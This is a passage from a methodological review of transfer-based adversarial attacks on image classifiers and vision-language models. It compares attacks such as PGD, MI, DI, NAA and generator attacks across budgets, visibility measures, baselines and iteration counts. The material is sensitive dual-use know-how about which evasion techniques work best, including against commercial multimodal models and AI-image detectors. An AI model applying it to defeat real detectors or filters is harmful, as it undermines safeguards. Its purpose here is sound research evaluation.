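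The next table shows how the recommendations change the results for seven attacks. The surrogate is a standard ResNet-50. The first three columns are averages over three standard targets, and the last column gives the success of the targeted attack on the surrogate.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255, on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
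| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 73.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 64.4% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 61.8% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

OPS ranks first in all three tests, and PGD ranks last or ties for last. The order between them varies much more. P2FA beats FAP by 13 points at 16/255 but trails it by 0.2 points at 4/255. Success on the surrogate stays above 94% for every untargeted attack at 4/255, so the drop in that column comes from weaker transfer, not failed optimisation.

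Wang and colleagues report that PGD images built on a robust Swin-B at 16/255 fooled standard models 78.5% of the time, more than OPS achieved from the standard ResNet-50. This supports their conclusion that scores on the usual test depend on the choice of surrogate as well as the attack. It is weaker evidence that damage to the picture explains the high rates at 16/255, because PGD from the standard ResNet-50 had the same L∞ budget and reached only 6.2%. A perturbation of up to 16/255 therefore doesn't by itself make standard models fail. The robust surrogate may produce longer perturbations, if its smoother gradients keep the same sign from step to step, or it may find object-level features that all the models use, in which case the transfer is genuine.

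As a control, researchers could add the perturbation made for one image to a different image and record how often the targets fail. The perturbation would keep its size and texture but no longer fit the picture, so any remaining success would be due to general damage. Researchers could subtract that share at each budget instead of abandoning the larger ones. The random ±0.1 patterns in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* suggest that the share is substantial at 25.5/255, at least for some commercial services. The share at 16/255 is still unknown.

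In the targeted test, Wang and colleagues ran their classifier attacks for ten iterations, while the 2026 review gives targeted attacks 300. AWT reached the chosen class on the surrogate for only 13.6% of images, and BFA for 27.0%. An image that doesn't fool the surrogate is unlikely to fool another model, so the near-zero transfer of these two attacks partly reflects unfinished optimisation. PGD's zero transfer rate is more informative because PGD succeeded on the surrogate 99.4% of the time.

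Smaller budgets also make it harder to tell attacks apart. At 4/255, the gap between MEF and AWT is half a point, or seven successes in 1,500 trials. If two attacks have success rates of around 8% and differ by one point, a test on separate samples would need about 11,500 images per attack to detect the difference four times out of five. Testing both attacks on the same images reduces that number, but this study's 500 images are too few to rank the attacks in the middle of the table. Robust targets make the problem worse, since transfer rates against them at 4/255 are often close to 1%.

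A 4/255 test is right for checking whether a defence is as robust as claimed, because RobustBench's ImageNet models were built for that budget. It also shows more clearly which models share weaknesses. But attackers have no reason to limit themselves to 4/255. If people don't notice a perturbation at 8/255 or 16/255, then success at those sizes is part of the threat, whatever its cause. Wang and colleagues use the larger budget only for targeted attacks, which would hide the difference between a model that fails at 8/255 and one that stays robust until 16/255.

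A curve over several budgets would show both, and it may take little compute to produce. Maho built images with different values of ε and found nearly the same success rates at a given L2 distortion, so the direction barely depended on the budget used to find it. If this holds for other attacks, researchers can build each perturbation once and multiply it by a few fixed factors, such as 1/4, 1/2 and 1, before sending it to the targets. Applying the same factor to every image also removes the need for an oracle, because an attacker could do this without any queries.

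## Visibility of perturbations at equal budgets

Researchers limit the size of a perturbation mainly because they assume that the attacker doesn't want people to notice it. A norm bound only approximates that goal, because it limits how much the pixel values change but not where or in what pattern. Brightening a whole photograph by 16 levels and covering it with coloured speckle of ±16 levels give the same L∞ norm and nearly the same L2 norm, but the speckle is much easier to see. Changing a wall in the photograph to another plausible colour exceeds any usual budget but may look natural.

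Perturbations can be visible at the usual budget of 16/255. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared altered images side by side with the originals and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255.

Attacks with the same budget can also differ in how easily people spot them. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 40 images from four attacks on vision-language models, all made at 16/255. They told the participants that half the images were perturbed and asked them to pick those 20. All 40 were perturbed, so the results show only which attacks stood out most. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA and about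 30% from each of the other two attacks. AnyAttack's perturbations had a slightly smaller L2 norm than SSA-CWA's, so L2 norm doesn't explain the gap between those two.

### Five measures of image quality

Zhao and colleagues benchmarked 23 attacks at 16/255 and compared the altered images with the originals using five measures other than the norm.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, with higher values for smaller changes. It carries the same information as the L2 length. In terms of Maho's distortion, the root-mean-square change per value on a scale of 0 to 255,

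$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{\text{dist}}$$

so no perturbation within a budget of 16/255 can score below 24.05. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images. ΔE is the average colour difference per pixel, calculated with a formula designed to match the differences that people perceive. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a neural network, here AlexNet, and measures how far apart its internal activations are. Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of altered images with the whole set of originals, using the mean and spread of their activations in an Inception v3 network. Lower values are better for ΔE, LPIPS and FID.

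The table shows the PGD baseline and six of the 23 attacks. ResNet-50 is the surrogate for most of them, and the success rates are for a vision transformer that misclassifies 5.3% of the unaltered images.

| Attack | Success on ViT | PSNR | SSIM | ΔE | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.2% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| MI (momentum) | 31.4% | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
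| DI (resizing and padding) | 36.9% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| FIA (feature loss) | 61.8% | 26.5 | 0.647 | 0.755 | 0.225 | 139.5 |
| RFA (robust surrogate) | 73.3% | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60.3 |
| BIA (generator) | 50.3% | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.400 | 230.5 |
| CDA (generator) | 82.1% | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1098.6 |

Almost every attack scored worse than PGD on almost every measure. Judging by the PSNR values, PGD typically changes each pixel value by about 10 levels and CDA by 15.7, so CDA uses nearly the whole budget everywhere. CDA's FID may be a misprint, because it is almost five times the next highest value at this budget, while four other attacks have a higher FID than CDA at 8/255.

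The same attack can rank very differently on different measures. RFA has the best SSIM of all the attacks, including PGD, but the second-worst PSNR. Its perturbations are large but smooth, so they leave edges and shapes mostly intact. A paper that reported only SSIM would present RFA as the least visible attack in the benchmark.

Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples which image looked better in 3,000 pairs. The students liked the generator attacks' images least, in line with most of the measures. All the pairs came from ten photographs. Because the students compared altered images with each other, the study ranks the attacks but doesn't show whether anyone would notice a single altered image.

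### What happens to a ranking

At equal budgets, MI beats PGD on all four standard targets. But MI's typical change per value is about 14.6 levels, against 10 for PGD, which confirms that momentum makes perturbations larger. Zhao and colleagues also give results at 8/255, which makes it possible to estimate MI's success rate at the same LPIPS as PGD. PGD's LPIPS at 16/255 lies 38% of the way from MI's LPIPS at 8/255 to its LPIPS at 16/255. The last column gives the estimate, calculated by linear interpolation between MI's success rates at those two budgets.

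| Target | PGD, 16/255 | MI, 16/255 | MI at PGD's LPIPS (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 85.7% | 74% |
| VGG-19 | 72.7% | 78.1% | 67% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 55.8% | 46% |
| ViT | 21.2% | 31.4% | 23% |

MI's lead disappears on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 and shrinks to about two points on Inception v3 and ViT. Repeating the calculation with any of the other four measures also puts PGD ahead on the first two targets and MI ahead on the other two. The straight line probably understates MI a little, because success tends to rise quickly at small budgets and then level off. Even so, much of MI's gain over PGD in this benchmark comes with more visible perturbations.

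The same isn't true of every improvement. DI beats PGD by 16 points on ViT with practically the same PSNR, SSIM, ΔE and LPIPS. FIA falls in between. It leads DI by 25 points on ViT at equal budgets, but by about 12 points at equal LPIPS, according to the same estimate. DI would win at equal FID, because FIA's images already have a worse FID at 8/255 (85.8) than DI's at 16/255 (66.1), and FIA succeeds on only 26.2% of images at 8/255. FID may be unfair to FIA, though, because it relies on Inception v3's internal activations, which feature attacks are designed to disrupt. FIA fools that network on 88.4% of images at 16/255, so part of its poor FID may reflect the attack's success rather than how the images look.

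Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, argue that the apparent conflict between transfer and invisibility comes from comparing attacks at one budget. They varied ε from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted success against each quality measure. At 16/255, PGD looks cleaner than OPS, with an LPIPS of 0.155 against 0.293, but its average success is only 32%, against 96% for OPS. The stronger attacks reach 32% with much smaller budgets, and at that success rate they score better than PGD on the quality measures.

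This is a good argument for curves, though 32% is a low success rate at which to match attacks. The average over eight models includes the surrogate. If PGD fools the surrogate every time, as it normally does, its success on the other seven is only about 22%. The curves also don't settle the question for momentum, because Dai and colleagues plot MI-FGSM only against their own modified version of it.

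That modified version shows that the budget controls visibility only loosely. It penalises the largest change in the perturbation, which leaves fewer values at the budget limit. At 16/255 it raised MI-FGSM's success from 42.9% to 44.2% and cut LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198, although both versions still reach the full budget at some pixels. Dai and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each attack. They used no human raters, so the evidence for lower visibility comes from automatic measures.

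### SCOOTER's test with human raters

"Unrestricted" attacks have no norm bound. They recolour parts of a picture or regenerate it with a diffusion model, and their designers usually claim that people won't notice. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested that claim with 346 people, after inviting 599 and excluding those who failed checks for colour vision, comprehension or attention. Each participant rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 adversarial images from one attack on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The images appeared in random order, without the originals beside them.

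An ordinary significance test would suit this question badly. It looks for a difference, and a small or noisy study can fail to find one even when the images look quite different. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, known as two one-sided tests (TOST). Let Δ be the average rating of real images minus that of modified ones. The test starts from the assumption that the two kinds of image differ noticeably, in one of two ways:

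$$H_{01}: \Delta < -0.2 \qquad\qquad H_{02}: \Delta > 0.2$$

An attack counts as imperceptible only if both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level. The margin of 0.2 reflects how much the average rating of real images varied in the first three experiments.

None of the attacks passed. The first six in the table had full access to the target, an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Attack | Method | Success on the target | Average rating, modified | Average rating, real | Gap |
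|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | transfer | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that people can tell the images apart, but even the smallest gap here is five times the margin. For GA-DMI-FSA, the p-value for $H_{02}$ is 0.99985, so a test in the opposite direction, for a gap above 0.2, would give a p-value of about 0.00015.

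GA-DMI-FSA builds its images on an ensemble and uses a second group of models to decide when the change is large enough. It is the unrestricted variant of a method that won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet. Fazlija and colleagues didn't test the winning entry, which limited its perturbations with a norm and chose the budget for each image. Their result for the variant is based on the 108 of 2,966 images that fooled the target. Images that fool a robust model may need unusually large changes, so these 108 could look worse than the attack's typical output.

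The robust target probably made all seven attacks more visible. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) also reports visible artefacts when an attack has to fool robust networks reliably. Fazlija and colleagues chose a robust target as a harder and more realistic test, but their ratings may overstate how visible the attacks are on standard models.

SCOOTER also shows that automatic measures can disagree strongly with human judgement. NCF got the best score on a relative of FID, although people found its images the most obviously modified. Sample size may explain much of this, because such distances tend to be too high for small sets of images. NCF produced about 2,700 successful images, while AdvPP, which scored worst, produced 241. Measures that compare each image with its original don't have this problem, but they did poorly too. Fazlija and colleagues correlated 15 of them with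 the ratings, separately for each attack. TOPIQ, the best overall, had a rank correlation of 0.46 for SemAdv and below 0.3 for the other attacks. LPIPS can also mislead. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), DiffAttack has an LPIPS of 0.124, far better than six other attacks, yet SCOOTER's participants rated its images close to "probably modified".

These correlations come from recoloured and regenerated images, and the measures may work better for the bounded noise that most transfer attacks add. A comparable study of norm-bounded attacks at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would test this.

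### When visibility matters

Many attackers don't need an invisible change. Nobody may look at an image that an automatic filter checks, and someone who does look usually has no original to compare it with. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter needs it to stay recognisable but may accept visible noise. For such attackers, a suitable limit is that people still see the same content, which allows some changes that a 16/255 budget rules out.

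This objection is sound, but other things besides visible noise can reveal an attack. Zhao and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise which of the 24 methods had produced an image, and it was right 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. It identified generator attacks perfectly. Almost all of CDA's images also received the same wrong label, "harp", which an operator could notice without looking at the images.

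The need for a visibility measure therefore depends on the comparison. A researcher testing a defence at the budget it was built for doesn't need one. Ranking attacks for situations where people will see the images, or comparing a norm-bounded attack with an unbounded one, requires success rates at matched visibility, preferably by more than one measure. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), a contest entry, reports 100% transfer from a ResNet-50 to a DenseNet-121 without any bound, against 15.4% for a conventional attack at 8/255. The two have nearly the same SSIM, 0.78 and 0.79. But SSIM also favours RFA's large, smooth changes, so it can't establish on its own that the two perturbations are equally hard to notice.

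Visibility also matters to someone passing off an AI-generated picture as a photograph. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of an attack on detectors of AI-generated images. They weaken the detector equally and both have an SSIM of about 0.96, but their LPIPS values are 0.24 and 0.38. The attacker's audience sees only the altered picture, so ratings of single images, as in SCOOTER, are more suitable here than any measure that needs the original.

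## Baselines, iterations and running time

Two attacks with the same perturbation budget, visibility, surrogate and target can still differ in how much computation they use per image. More computation often improves transfer, whatever the idea behind the attack. A new attack can also look good because its designers compared it with a weak baseline, such as plain I-FGSM, which performs far worse than standard techniques combined. In a fair test, the baseline uses the same computation and standard techniques as the new attack and omits only the new idea.

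### Counting gradient evaluations

*I-FGSM* and its relatives spend each iteration on a forward pass, which computes the surrogate's loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient with respect to the image. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) describes this as the basic cost of an iterative attack. Many newer attacks go through both passes several times per iteration. If an attack runs $T$ iterations and computes gradients for $K$ copies of the image on $M$ surrogates at each one, the total per image is

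$$G = T \cdot K \cdot M$$

The copies usually differ by a random transformation $\tau_k$, such as a shift or added noise, and the attacker averages their gradients:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_s(\tau_k(x'_t)), y)$$

Averaging the gradient over $K$ altered copies of the image makes it depend less on how the surrogate responds to one exact set of pixel values, so the perturbation tends to transfer better. It also requires $K$ times as many gradients. Over ten iterations, MI-FGSM computes 10 gradients per image, and an attack that averages 20 copies computes 200. Wang and colleagues observe that many recent attacks improve transfer by computing more gradients, and they ask researchers to report the extra computation. In their review, every untargeted iterative attack runs for ten iterations, so $T$ is the same for all of them but $K$ is not.

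### VT, IR and TAIG against equal-cost baselines

Li and colleagues tested three attacks whose designers credit a new way of computing the gradient for their success, although all three also average over many altered copies of the input. VT, for example, adds random noise and runs 20 backward passes per iteration. For each attack, Li and colleagues built a baseline with the same kind of augmentation and number of backward passes, but without the new gradient computation.

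| Attack | Its own idea | Augmentation in the equal-cost baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VT | corrects the gradient using the gradients at noisy neighbours | uniform noise |
| IR | penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation | randomly dropped patches of the perturbation |
| TAIG | uses integrated gradients instead of the plain gradient | scaling and uniform noise |

Averaged over the ten surrogates, all three baselines reduced the targets' accuracy more than the attacks did, and the same happened under the L2 budget. Li and colleagues conclude that augmentation and averaging, rather than the papers' main ideas, may account for most of these methods' success.

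That conclusion is well supported, because each baseline differs from its attack in little else. VT, IR and TAIG do beat I-FGSM, but someone who compared them only with a one-copy baseline would attribute a real improvement to the wrong cause. The result applies to averages over surrogates, so one of the three ideas could still help on a particular network.

### A stronger back-end

Li and colleagues then searched for the best combination of standard techniques. The candidates included a random start, three kinds of momentum (MI, NI and PI) and six augmentations. The augmentations were DI, TI, Admix, SI (which scales the pixel values), and two borrowed from the attacks above, uniform noise (UN) and dropped patches (DP). They ran every combination from each of the ten surrogates with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

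SI and Admix normally average several copies per iteration, but here they used only one, so every combination took about as much computation as plain I-FGSM.

| Combination | Average accuracy left on the targets |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 91.58% |
| PGD (random start) | 91.84% |
| I-FGSM with noise | 89.32% |
| I-FGSM with scaling | 88.26% |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 87.64% |
| Noise, dropped patches, DI, TI and PI momentum | 42.42% |
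| The same with scaling added | 43.28% |
| The same with Admix added | 44.11% |

Noise, scaling and momentum each lower accuracy by no more than four points when added alone. The full combination lowers it by 49 points, so most of the gain must come from DI, TI and dropped patches, or from how the techniques work together. Adding more augmentation usually helped, but scaling and Admix made the best combination slightly worse. Li and colleagues suggest that scaling and Admix, together with dropped patches, change the image so much that it no longer resembles the surrogate's training images.

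No single back-end was best with every surrogate. Adding scaling lowered the targets' accuracy from 52.98% to 44.00% with EfficientNetV2-M as the surrogate, but raised it from 35.70% to 42.92% with ResNet-50. Li and colleagues left every technique at its default settings because tuning every combination would have taken too much computation. Their recommended back-end, UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM, is therefore a strong baseline but probably not the strongest available.

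### NAA's lead disappears

The choice of back-end matters most for attacks that change the loss or the surrogate, since researchers usually test these on I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. NAA, for example, estimates how much each neuron in a middle layer contributes to the surrogate's output, then disrupts the neurons that contribute most. On I-FGSM, NAA had the lowest average target accuracy of the attacks that change the gradient computation.

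| Targets and L∞ budget | I-FGSM | NAA on I-FGSM | Stronger back-end alone | NAA on stronger back-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine standard models, 8/255 | 91.58% | 72.65% | 42.42% | 42.60% |
| 15 additional models, 8/255 | 93.36% | 79.27% | 52.65% | 53.48% |
| Nine standard models, 16/255 | 83.71% | 44.67% | 22.73% | 22.93% |
| Three robust models, 8/255 | 96.25% | 94.80% | 94.72% | 94.27% |

On standard targets, NAA's average lead of 14 to 39 points becomes a deficit of less than one point with the new, stronger back-end. Poor settings probably don't explain this, because Li and colleagues tuned NAA for the new back-end and ran the back-end itself with default settings. The results varied by source model. With the new back-end, NAA still lowered accuracy by about four points from Inception v3 and five from MLP-Mixer-B, but it raised accuracy by two points from ResNet-50.

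FIA, the other attack that targets important features, did worse. It lowered average accuracy by 11.5 points on I-FGSM but raised it by 11.7 on the stronger back-end. The gain from ILA++, which also works on a middle layer, fell from nearly twelve points to less than one. One possible reason is that feature losses and augmentation both keep the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely, so using both adds little to using one. That doesn't explain why FIA weakened the attack on the stronger back-end, which Li and colleagues didn't investigate.

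This test may disadvantage NAA and FIA, because Li and colleagues chose the back-end that worked best alone, and another combination might suit these attacks better. Searching for the best back-end separately for each attack would settle this but take a lot of computation. The current result still shows that someone who already uses the recommended back-end gains nothing on average by adding NAA.

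### Attacks that keep a gain

Some attacks do improve on the stronger back-end. SGM lowered the targets' accuracy with every surrogate it could run on, and PNA and SE helped on several of the vision transformers. With an L2 budget of 5, PNA with DeiT-B as the surrogate was the strongest attack, leaving the targets at 29.33% accuracy. These three attacks change how gradients pass through a network's skip connections or attention blocks, or how the surrogate uses its intermediate layers. Input augmentation can't easily imitate these changes, which may be why the attacks still help.

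Attacks that retrain the surrogate changed places almost completely. All the results below come from a ResNet-50 surrogate at 8/255.

| Surrogate | Target accuracy, I-FGSM | Target accuracy, stronger back-end |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| RFA (adversarially trained) | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| DRA (fine-tuned to push images away from the normal distribution) | 48.55% | 51.10% |
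| MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% |

With I-FGSM as the back-end, RFA looks like the best method, with a gain of 40 points. On the stronger back-end, it does worse than the ordinary ResNet-50, and only MoreBayesian and LGV help. The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. At 16/255, RFA lowered accuracy on the stronger back-end from 15.30% to 9.67%, which fits the earlier evidence that robust surrogates are more useful against standard targets at large budgets.

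### Generator attacks

Generator attacks are harder to compare at equal computation, because most of it happens before the attacker has chosen an image. Li and colleagues trained all the generators against a ResNet-152 and compared them with their own stronger back-end on the same surrogate, again at 8/255.

| Attack | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Average over ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
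| GAPF | 6.2% | 14.6% | 59.8% | 85.8% | 52.9% |
| BIA | 19.2% | 28.4% | 87.1% | 91.2% | 68.2% |
| CDA | 31.5% | 57.2% | 72.0% | 85.1% | 70.0% |
| TTP | 32.1% | 59.1% | 91.9% | 94.5% | 77.9% |
| C-GSP | 43.7% | 70.6% | 91.8% | 90.2% | 80.2% |
| Stronger back-end | 7.1% | 10.2% | 29.2% | 49.5% | 31.1% |

GAPF came close to the back-end on the older convolutional networks and slightly beat it on VGG-19. GAPF transferred poorly to transformers, where the back-end did much better. TTP and C-GSP are at a disadvantage here because they were designed for targeted attacks.

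Zhao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding generator attacks the most successful overall. They used a budget of 16/255 and tested each iterative attack with only its own core technique, so no baseline combined momentum with several augmentations. The budget alone makes a large difference. Against a ViT, CDA beat DI by 45 points at 16/255 but trailed it at 8/255 (15.9% against 20.7%).

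A generator is trained only once, so the computation per image falls as the attacker perturbs more images. If training takes one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with one surrogate gradient for each, an iterative attack with 100 gradients per image reaches the same total after 12,800 images. The generator needs fewer gradients only when the attacker has more images than that. A generator that handles only one target class must be trained again for each class. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that training one for every class and surrogate was prohibitive, and so compares targeted attacks on only ten classes. On those ten, iterative attacks with a fine-tuning step did about as well as TTP and C-GSP, and better when the target model was DenseNet-121 or VGG-16.

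### Equal settings within a category

Zhao and colleagues sorted 23 attacks into five categories and compared each attack only with others in its category. For each category, they looked for the best value of the most important setting and used it for every attack. They also removed any extra techniques that the original papers had included. By their count, only about half of the earlier papers' comparisons were fair in this sense. The paper that introduced TI, for instance, never compared it directly with DI.

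The input augmentation attacks SI, VT and Admix average gradients over several copies of the image at each iteration, but the papers that introduced them compared them with versions of DI and TI that use one copy. In attacks transferred from Inception v3 to a ResNet-50, VT with 20 copies succeeded on 68.62% of images and DI with one copy on 65.38%, but DI with 20 copies reached 76.46%. More copies helped all five attacks, so a researcher could make almost any of them look best by giving it more copies than the others.

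Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's strength to the diversity of its augmented images, which they measured by how much the augmentation changes the surrogate's top score. DI scored 0.23, more than a hundred times TI's score, and Admix scored lowest. The measure identifies the best and worst attacks, but it ranks SI above VT, even though VT transferred better to all four standard targets. Zhao and colleagues also describe DI and TI as consistently the best two, but in their main results, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, VT beat TI on Inception v3 and the ViT.

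The published success rates can be used to check whether newer attacks beat older ones under equal settings. The table compares the newest attack in each category with an older one by average success on the four standard targets. The surrogate is ResNet-50, except for the generators, which used a ResNet-152.

| Category | Newest attack | 16/255 | 8/255 | Older attack | 16/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
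| Gradient stabilisation | PI (2021) | 69.8% | 52.5% | NI (2020) | 65.4% | 47.2% |
| Input augmentation | Admix (2021) | 62.5% | 48.4% | DI (2019) | 76.2% | 62.8% |
| Feature losses | NAA (2022) | 83.0% | 62.7% | FIA (2021) | 86.2% | 63.1% |
| Changed surrogate | DSM (2023) | 67.8% | 52.1% | RFA, L2-trained surrogate (2021) | 87.0% | 73.6% |
| Generators | BIA (2022) | 83.4% | 53.7% | GAPF (2021) | 92.7% | 65.6% |

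The newest attack leads in only one category, gradient stabilisation. FIA's lead over NAA at 8/255 is too small to mean much, but the other three older attacks win clearly at both budgets. In TA-Bench, however, PI was almost tied with MI and NI after 100 iterations without augmentation.

Using the same settings within each category of attack doesn't make the categories comparable. Zhao and colleagues ran the gradient stabilisation attacks for 10 iterations and the other iterative attacks for 50. The input augmentation attacks also used five copies of the image at each iteration, so DI computed 250 gradients per image and MI only 10. This may explain some of DI's lead over MI, although more iterations wouldn't have helped MI, whose success falls if it runs for much longer.

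They also found that adding DI or MI to the attacks in another category barely changed the order within that category. This does not necessarily contradict the reversals in TA-Bench, because the two tests measure different things. Adding one technique can leave two attacks in the same order while both lose their lead over the baseline. The stronger back-end also combines five techniques, a much larger change than adding DI or MI alone.

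### When targeted attacks converge

The right number of iterations depends on whether the attack is targeted. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) showed that the usual limit of 20 or fewer iterations had made targeted transfer look nearly impossible without extra training. Untargeted attacks converge quickly, and researchers had applied the same limit to targeted attacks, which keep improving for much longer. With enough iterations, simple attacks that need no extra data or training beat TTP, which trains a generator for each target class. DI made the biggest difference, while MI or TI alone barely helped.

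They also replaced the loss. Let $z_j$ be the surrogate's score for class $j$ before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and let $p_t$ be the probability of the target class. Cross-entropy and its gradient with respect to the target score are

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t$$

As the attack succeeds on the surrogate, $p_t$ approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks towards zero. At $p_t = 0.99$ it is 50 times smaller than at $p_t = 0.5$. The logit loss uses the score directly:

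$$\mathcal{L}_{Logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{Logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

The gradient of the logit loss with respect to the target score $z_t$ never shrinks, so the attack can keep raising $z_t$ after the surrogate's probability for the target class is close to 1. The logit loss did much better than cross-entropy when Zhao, Liu and Larson ran both for many iterations.

Shrinking gradients may not be the whole explanation. I-FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so a uniformly smaller gradient produces the same step unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent accurately. The two losses also point in different directions. The full cross-entropy gradient is

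$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{CE} = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j \left(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_t\right)$$

so it lowers the scores of the rival classes that the surrogate currently finds most likely, while the logit loss only raises the target's score. Which classes count as close rivals may be specific to the surrogate, and that could make the cross-entropy direction transfer less well.

Later measurements show that short runs can understate an attack's success rate. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), the logit attack succeeded on 31.4% of images after 20 iterations for one pair of convolutional networks, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. For a harder pair, the rates were 3.1%, 8.6% and 10.9%. Stopping at 20 iterations would therefore understate the 300-iteration rate by a factor of 2.3 for the first pair and 3.5 for the second, which also distorts comparisons between surrogates and targets.

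The ranking of attacks can also depend on the number of iterations. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) proposes RAP, which looks for perturbations that still work after small opposing changes to the image. The RAP-LS variant adds these opposing changes only later in the run. The table shows targeted success from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 with Admix as the base attack.

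| Iterations | Admix | Admix with RAP | Admix with RAP-LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 14.6% | 5.7% |
| 200 | 5.9% | 16.6% | 18.5% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 17.1% | 19.6% |

After 10 iterations, RAP appears to reduce success, and after 100, RAP-LS appears to give no benefit. By 400, both succeed about three times as often as the baseline. RAP computes extra gradients at each iteration to find the opposing changes, so comparing methods at equal iterations favours it. Running the baseline for longer wouldn't close the gap, because it stops improving after 100 iterations. A fairer test at equal compute would let the baseline average more copies instead.

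### Too many iterations

Zhao and colleagues found that MI, NI and PI reach their best untargeted transfer within about 10 iterations, after which transfer can fall as the perturbation fits the surrogate more closely. The same happened when the target was a ViT or PubDef, a defence built against transfer attacks. The other categories of iterative attack kept improving and needed about 50 iterations. A single iteration count therefore can't suit every attack, since 10 is too few for DI and 50 may be too many for MI. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against iterations for every attack, which would show whether it ran for too few or too many.

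TA-Bench ran every attack for 100 iterations and may therefore have understated how well momentum works alone. This matters less for the stronger back-end, since its augmentations probably reduce overfitting, but it could explain why MI-FGSM lowered accuracy by only four points there.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a similar plateau for its own targeted attack on commercial vision-language models. Average success over six models was 69.5% after 100 iterations, 85.5% after 300, 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. Each average covers 600 image pairs, so the one-point difference between 300 and 500 iterations is six pairs. The paper uses 300 as its default because average success was highest there. A zero-query attacker couldn't have chosen the number that way, although using 500 would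 have lowered average success by only about one point.

### Equal time instead of equal iterations

Suya and colleagues argue that fixing the number of iterations is unfair, because an attacker wants the highest success within a given time, regardless of the number of steps. They tested 11 attacks based on I-FGSM, chosen to cover a wide range of running times. They generated adversarial images on four surrogates at once, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, from 100 images that all the targets classified correctly.

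Targeted attacks were conventionally run for 40 iterations. Suya and colleagues first extended this to 100, and most attacks improved. They then let each attack run for 30 minutes per batch of five images. Against DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with DI, was slightly worse than SMI-FGSM at the same number of iterations. But it ran nearly twice as fast, because SMI-FGSM averages gradient information from different regions of the image. Given the same time, MIDI-FGSM completed about twice as many iterations and did better.

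MIDI-FGSM and Admix-FGSM had similar success rates at equal iterations, but MIDI-FGSM was much better at equal time. Its success rate rose from below 20% at 40 iterations to nearly 80% in less time than Admix-FGSM took to run 40 iterations. SMIMI-FGSM, which adds momentum to SMI-FGSM, improved from about 75% to about 85%.

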